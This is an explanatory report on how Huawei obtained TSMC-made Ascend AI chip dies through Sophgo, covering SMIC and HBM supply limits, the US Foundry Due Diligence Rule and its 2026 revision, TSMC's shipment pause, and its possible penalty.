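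SMIC's N+3 process may be limiting production. Because it is new and the 60,000 wafers cover all of SMIC's advanced processes, N+3 may account for only a small share of them. Its yield for large dies is also unknown. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports the density and efficiency of N+3 from a teardown of a phone chip, but a teardown cannot show how many dies SMIC had to throw away. Packaging could also be limiting production. Gulf News attributes part of the 2025 shortage to the difficulty of putting two dies in one package. The prediction that SMIC would no longer limit production is therefore unproven, at least for the 950PR.

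It is also unclear whether Huawei has used up its TSMC dies. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei's 2024 and 2025 Ascend processors needed between 2.0 and 2.6 million dies, depending on assembly losses. If TSMC made all of them, Huawei would have entered 2026 with 300,000 to 900,000 of its 2.9 million TSMC dies left. Those could cover between about a quarter and all of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects for 2026. If Huawei used some SMIC dies before 2026, it would have had that many more TSMC dies left.

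There seems to be no public teardown of the Ascend 950 either. Analysts attribute its dies to SMIC for much the same reasons they once attributed the 910B's dies to SMIC, but the attribution is more plausible now that TSMC has cut off Sophgo and reviewed its customers.

### Memory after 2026

Huawei does not seem to expect the shortage to end soon. According to the report that Stan summarises, it has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, planned for the first quarter of 2027, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. US rules bar both companies from selling HBM to China, so the memory would have to come from smugglers or existing stocks. Both companies say they comply with the rules.

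Huawei is also developing its own HBM. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports a design with twice as many data connections in the same area as the chips Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. The design will not ease the shortage unless a Chinese factory can make it in large numbers.

CXMT's expansion should help more. Epoch AI uses forecasts that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, more than three times as many as in 2026. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, will compete for that memory, so Epoch AI lowers its estimate of Huawei's share from 75 to 65 per cent. Huawei could then produce the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year with Chinese HBM alone. That is only slightly more than the 880,000 it may reach in 2026 with the help of stockpiled foreign HBM, smuggling and slower memory.

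Huawei could stretch its memory supply by giving each processor less memory for the same computing power. It would then need more processor dies for every memory stack, and Epoch AI notes that this could make SMIC's wafer production the limit again.

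## Would the rules adopted since have stopped the Sophgo orders?

The rules would probably have stopped the orders if Sophgo had placed them in its own name. Since January 2025, US rules have required foundries to treat advanced logic chips as restricted AI chips unless a trusted company vouches for them, and nobody could have vouched for the chip Sophgo ordered. The rules are weaker against a front company that appears to be Taiwanese or European. For well over a year, it was also unclear whether they required a licence for shipments to unvetted companies outside China.

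### From TSMC's halt to a general rule

TSMC suspended shipments to Xiamen Sophgo, one of the Sophgo companies, in mid-October 2024, according to Asia Times. The Chinese news site Jiwei.com reported on 8 November that TSMC had destroyed all the wafers involved, presumably only the undelivered ones, because Huawei had already been selling processors with these dies for some time.

The Commerce Department then ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain chips of 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers from Monday 11 November, according to The Express Tribune's *US orders Taiwan Semiconductor to stop advanced chip shipments to China* (2024). The order covered chips for AI accelerators and graphics processors. It came as a letter, so it bound only TSMC, which still had to decide which of its customers' designs were for AI.

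On 16 January 2025 the US put Sophgo on the Entity List, with a presumption that officials will refuse any licence to supply it. The Bureau of Industry and Security also attached a footnote that extends the listing to chips made abroad with US technology. TSMC had already cut Sophgo off, so in practice the listing stopped other foundries from taking over the orders. But a listing works only against companies the government has already identified. PowerAIR, the Singapore firm listed on the same day, had been registered for only 16 months.

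The fourth measure, published that same day, was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It did not depend on knowing the customer's name. Foundries had to comply from 31 January.

### How the Foundry Due Diligence Rule works

The US had required a licence for the most powerful AI chips sent to China since October 2022, and it tightened the limits a year later. The limits depend on a chip's performance, which a foundry often learned from its customer, so a customer could avoid the licence by understating it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes this as one of two ways around the controls. The other was to order through a non-Chinese company, which mostly did not need a licence.

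The Foundry Due Diligence Rule reverses the burden of proof. It applies to logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre process or anything more advanced. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export such a chip must presume that it is a restricted AI chip designed for data centres. The Bureau chose the process as the test because a foundry always knows which process it is using. The customer's own assurance is no longer enough to overcome the presumption. Somebody in a position of trust has to vouch for the chip:

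| Who vouches | Who qualifies | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | companies vetted by the US government | the chip's processing performance, in total and relative to its area |
| Authorised designer | companies based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, with no parent in China | customer information, which the foundry reports to the US government |
| The foundry | a foundry that packages the chip itself, outside China | a statement that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
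| Approved packaging company | companies vetted by the US government | the same statement about the package |

The first list of approved designers named 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. Companies based in China, or with an ultimate parent there, cannot join it because the Bureau believes they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. The same exclusion applies to packaging companies.

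The limit of 30 billion transistors is meant to separate AI processors from ordinary chips. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry estimates the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. The limit applies to the total for all the dies in a package, so a designer cannot get under it by splitting a large processor into several small dies.

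### Applying the rule to Sophgo's die

TSMC made the die on a 7-nanometre-class process, so the presumption would have applied. Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorised designer because it is based in Beijing. TSMC could not have vouched for the package either, because it apparently delivered bare dies for packaging in China. Quliang, the suspected packager, is a Chinese company and so is ineligible for the approved list.

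Sending the silicon to an approved packager in Taiwan would not have helped, because the die has too many transistors. Their density can be roughly estimated from the N7 dimensions that WikiChip Fuse published. A simple logic gate with four transistors is typically three gate pitches wide and one cell high, which gives about 69 million transistors per square millimetre with TSMC's fast cells and 97 million with its dense ones. A die of 665 square millimetres would then have 46 to 65 billion transistors, well over the limit. The 910C has twice as many.

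TSMC would therefore have had to apply to US officials for a licence to ship the die to Sophgo. The officials could in theory have approved it, but they would have seen that a very large AI die was going to a Chinese company, and they had already made such licences hard to get.

The older checks were much easier to get past:

| Check | In force from | Would it have raised the question? | Did it rely on Sophgo's word? |
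|---|---|---|---|
| Is Huawei a party to the order? | August 2020 | only if TSMC knew or suspected it | yes, for the final user |
| Is the chip too powerful for China? | October 2022, tightened in 2023 | yes, if TSMC knew the true performance | largely |
| Does the product have over 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory? | November 2023 | possibly | yes, for the memory |
| Is it a logic chip at 16/14 nanometres or below? | January 2025 | yes | no |

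The check for 50 billion transistors was a "red flag", a warning sign that obliges an exporter to look into an order. The Bureau introduced it so that foundries would not have to accept a customer's description of a chip. Sophgo's die could have had just under or well over 50 billion transistors, depending on the cells used for the estimate. A bare die has no memory attached, so TSMC would have had to ask what the finished product would contain.

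The Bureau described in the 2025 rule how a customer could exploit this by ordering a die just below the threshold and hiring another company to build it into a package that exceeded the limits. The Bureau did not name Sophgo, but the description closely matches what is known of the Ascend orders.

### What a better front company could do

Huawei could have tried to order the dies through a company in Taiwan, Japan or Europe instead. Under the 2025 rule, such a company counts as an authorised designer if it has no Chinese parent and agrees to hand over certain information. The foundry can then treat the presumption as overcome, however large the die is.

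The foundry must complete a questionnaire about the customer. It covers whether the designer is a genuine business, whether any party to the deal is on a US list of restricted companies, and whether there are warning signs, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. Before going ahead, the foundry must investigate any worrying answer it cannot explain.

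Many of these answers depend on what the customer says or on ownership records, and Huawei does not seem to have needed shares in Sophgo. A working chip company with Taiwanese owners and a secret agreement with Huawei might pass. But the foundry must also send the US government a quarterly report listing the products and quantities sold. An official who saw tens of thousands of wafers going to a little-known designer would have good reason to ask who was buying the finished processors. If officials read these reports, they are probably the most useful protection against a well-disguised front company.

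The authorised status was supposed to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, designers would have had to apply for full approval to keep it, and even then they would have kept it for only 180 days. Six days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed it to 31 December 2026. Some designers could therefore remain authorised until late June 2027 without having passed the government's vetting.

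### Did the rule still require a licence after May 2025?

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule determines how a foundry must classify a chip, but the licence requirement for chips in the restricted class came from other rules. It came from the 2022 and 2023 controls for shipments to China, and from the AI Diffusion Rule for most of the rest of the world. The AI Diffusion Rule was a January 2025 measure that would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips.

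On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime a foundry could argue that it still had to presume a chip was restricted but no longer needed a licence to send it to a country such as Singapore.

On 31 May 2026, the department confirmed that companies headquartered in China still needed licences for advanced chips wherever their subsidiaries were, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). The guidance did not cover a foundry's sales to companies that appeared to have no Chinese parent.

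Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), raised this in a letter of 17 July to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau. She argued that the department had inadvertently removed the licence requirement that made the foundry rule effective. She also pointed out that the Bureau had published further guidance on 17 June in a file whose name began with "fdd-faqs", apparently for "Foundry Due Diligence". The Bureau later renamed the file, and the guidance did not address the foundry rule. This suggests that officials had considered guidance for foundries and dropped it, and Warren cites a Politico headline to the same effect.

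John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Kessler on 6 August with much the same concern, but described the problem more mildly, as an ambiguity. As far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect, and many in the industry already assumed that the licence requirement survived. He wanted the department to confirm that it did before a foundry adopted the opposite reading or used it as a defence. He proposed either a short clarification or a new rule that formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and set a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries.

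Both letters cite the Sophgo orders as an example of what the gap would allow. Warren wrote that the gap brought back "the very circumstances" in which Huawei had obtained the dies. This is only partly right, because Sophgo was openly a Chinese company and the licence requirement for China did not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule. Even without that rule, TSMC would have had to presume that Sophgo's die was restricted and apply for a licence.

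PowerAIR is a better example. It was registered in Singapore, whose designers cannot be authorised. Under the original rules, TSMC would have needed a licence to send it a large AI die. After May 2025, TSMC could have argued that it didn't need one, unless it knew or suspected that a Chinese company was behind the order. *Moolenaar* (2026), a House Select Committee on China press release about the August letter, describes this risk more accurately than the letter does, as sales to companies "covertly operating as a front" for Chinese ones.

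### What the Commerce Department said

The department seems to have given no direct public answer in the summer of 2026. According to Warren, Kessler testified on 14 July that a chipmaker that supplied advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. But he did not confirm that the department was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement.

A front company exists to hide the real buyer from the foundry, so a ban on supplying Chinese front companies helps mainly when the foundry has some reason for suspicion. A worldwide licence requirement would make the foundry stop and apply for a licence even if the customer's story was convincing.

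The department's actions suggest more clearly that the rule was still in force. In April 2026, almost a year after it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it extended the foundry rule's deadline for exemption applications, which would have been unnecessary if the rule no longer applied. This shows that the department thought the presumption still applied, but not that it would punish a foundry for shipping to Singapore without a licence.

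### The rule of November 2026

The department replaced the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), presented the new rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres. The release did not mention foundries, although the rule changed their obligations considerably.

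According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), designers who are neither approved nor authorised now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption, and which ways remain depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The Straits Times reports that TSMC can no longer clear a chip for the affected Chinese customers by having the chip's technical characteristics checked. These customers' advanced chips need a licence unless an exception applies.

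The change also affects designers in other countries. 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the US had sharply cut back the fast track through approved packaging companies. Chipmakers had used this route to handle orders from designers in third countries quickly. According to the article, the US wanted to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies abroad.

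The new rule formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It restores the earlier licence requirements for China and several other groups of countries, and extends them to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A restricted die for a company like PowerAIR would therefore need a licence again. The new rule also narrows the exceptions to the foundry rule, which shows that the department regards the foundry rule as binding.

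The revision would have changed little for Sophgo's die, because the die already failed every test in the 2025 version. It mainly affects smaller chips. By the same estimate as before, 30 billion transistors on N7 take up roughly 310 to 430 square millimetres. That is enough for a useful AI processor, and a Chinese designer could have had one made at TSMC without a licence if an approved company packaged it. A source told Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre technology until 19 November. This route may explain their access, but Reuters could not verify how those chips were made.

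If that source is right, TSMC contributed to China's supply of AI chips beyond the Ascend. An estimate based on Chinese fabs would also have missed these chips, even though nobody had to hide them.

Authorised designers keep that status for now, so the revision does not remove the risk of a front company in Taiwan or Europe. The details may also change. The department is accepting comments for 60 days after publication, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

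### TSMC pauses shipments

On the day the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. Two people told Reuters that TSMC had instructed staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. TSMC would generally limit Chinese designers to its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC said it would comply with the new regulations "as applicable" and did not comment on market rumours.

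The pause also affects chips unrelated to AI. TSMC is also holding some orders from designers outside China while it checks them, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026). Many chips for cars and consumer electronics still use 14- and 16-nanometre processes, and a low transistor count or the absence of high-bandwidth memory no longer guarantees them an exemption. The US has not banned these chips, and TSMC may release many of them after its checks.

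The January 2025 rule had already ended foundries' reliance on the specifications that customers provide, although *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) attributes that change to the November rule. The November rule goes further. For some customers, assurance from a packaging company that the US government had approved is no longer enough.

### TSMC has not been fined, as far as is publicly known

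Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, but SamMobile and Patel et al. treated the penalty as a fact. In the same story, carried by Claims Journal, Reuters said the US had taken no public action against TSMC.

The figure reflects the legal maximum of twice the value of the illegal transactions. A settlement could be far lower, as it was for Seagate and Bosch. TSMC would normally first receive a proposed charging letter and have 30 days to respond.

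Kessler told senators at his nomination hearing in February 2025 that the reports of TSMC chips going to Huawei were "a huge concern". The next month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "dramatic increase" in enforcement and fines. Yet Moolenaar still described the penalty as "potential" in August 2026, and no charging letter or settlement has become public.

The reason the case has taken so long is unknown. The US was negotiating trade with Taiwan, and in March 2025 TSMC had announced another $100 billion of investment in American factories. Either could have made officials reluctant to impose a record penalty, but Reuters could not determine how the administration planned to proceed. The case may also be hard to investigate, since much of the evidence about where the dies went is in China.

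### How much could TSMC have known?

TSMC argued in its annual report for 2024 that a foundry's place in the supply chain limits what it can know about who uses its chips and how. This is true of the final buyer, since TSMC's records end with delivery to its customer.

The Bureau accepted part of this argument when it wrote the foundry rule. It acknowledged that contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's confidential design files, and that a chip's performance can be hard to work out from those files. TSMC may therefore have held the Ascend layout without anyone being allowed or asked to study its purpose.

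TSMC had reason to question the order even without studying the layout. It knew the die's area, the process, the size of the order and that Sophgo was Chinese. Lennart Heim of RAND considered an AI design from a Chinese customer reason enough to refuse.

Before 2025, TSMC also had a duty to follow up on warning signs. Under the Bureau's standard practice, an exporter who notices a red flag has to ask about the product's use, user and destination. If the answers do not resolve the doubt, the exporter should ask the Bureau for an opinion or apply for a licence. TSMC may have asked Sophgo such questions and received plausible answers, but there is no public account of this.

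TSMC's argument is therefore a reasonable defence against the charge that it knowingly supplied Huawei, but a much weaker one against the charge that it made a restricted AI chip for a Chinese company without a licence. The second charge depends on the chip and where Sophgo is based, regardless of who the final buyer was.
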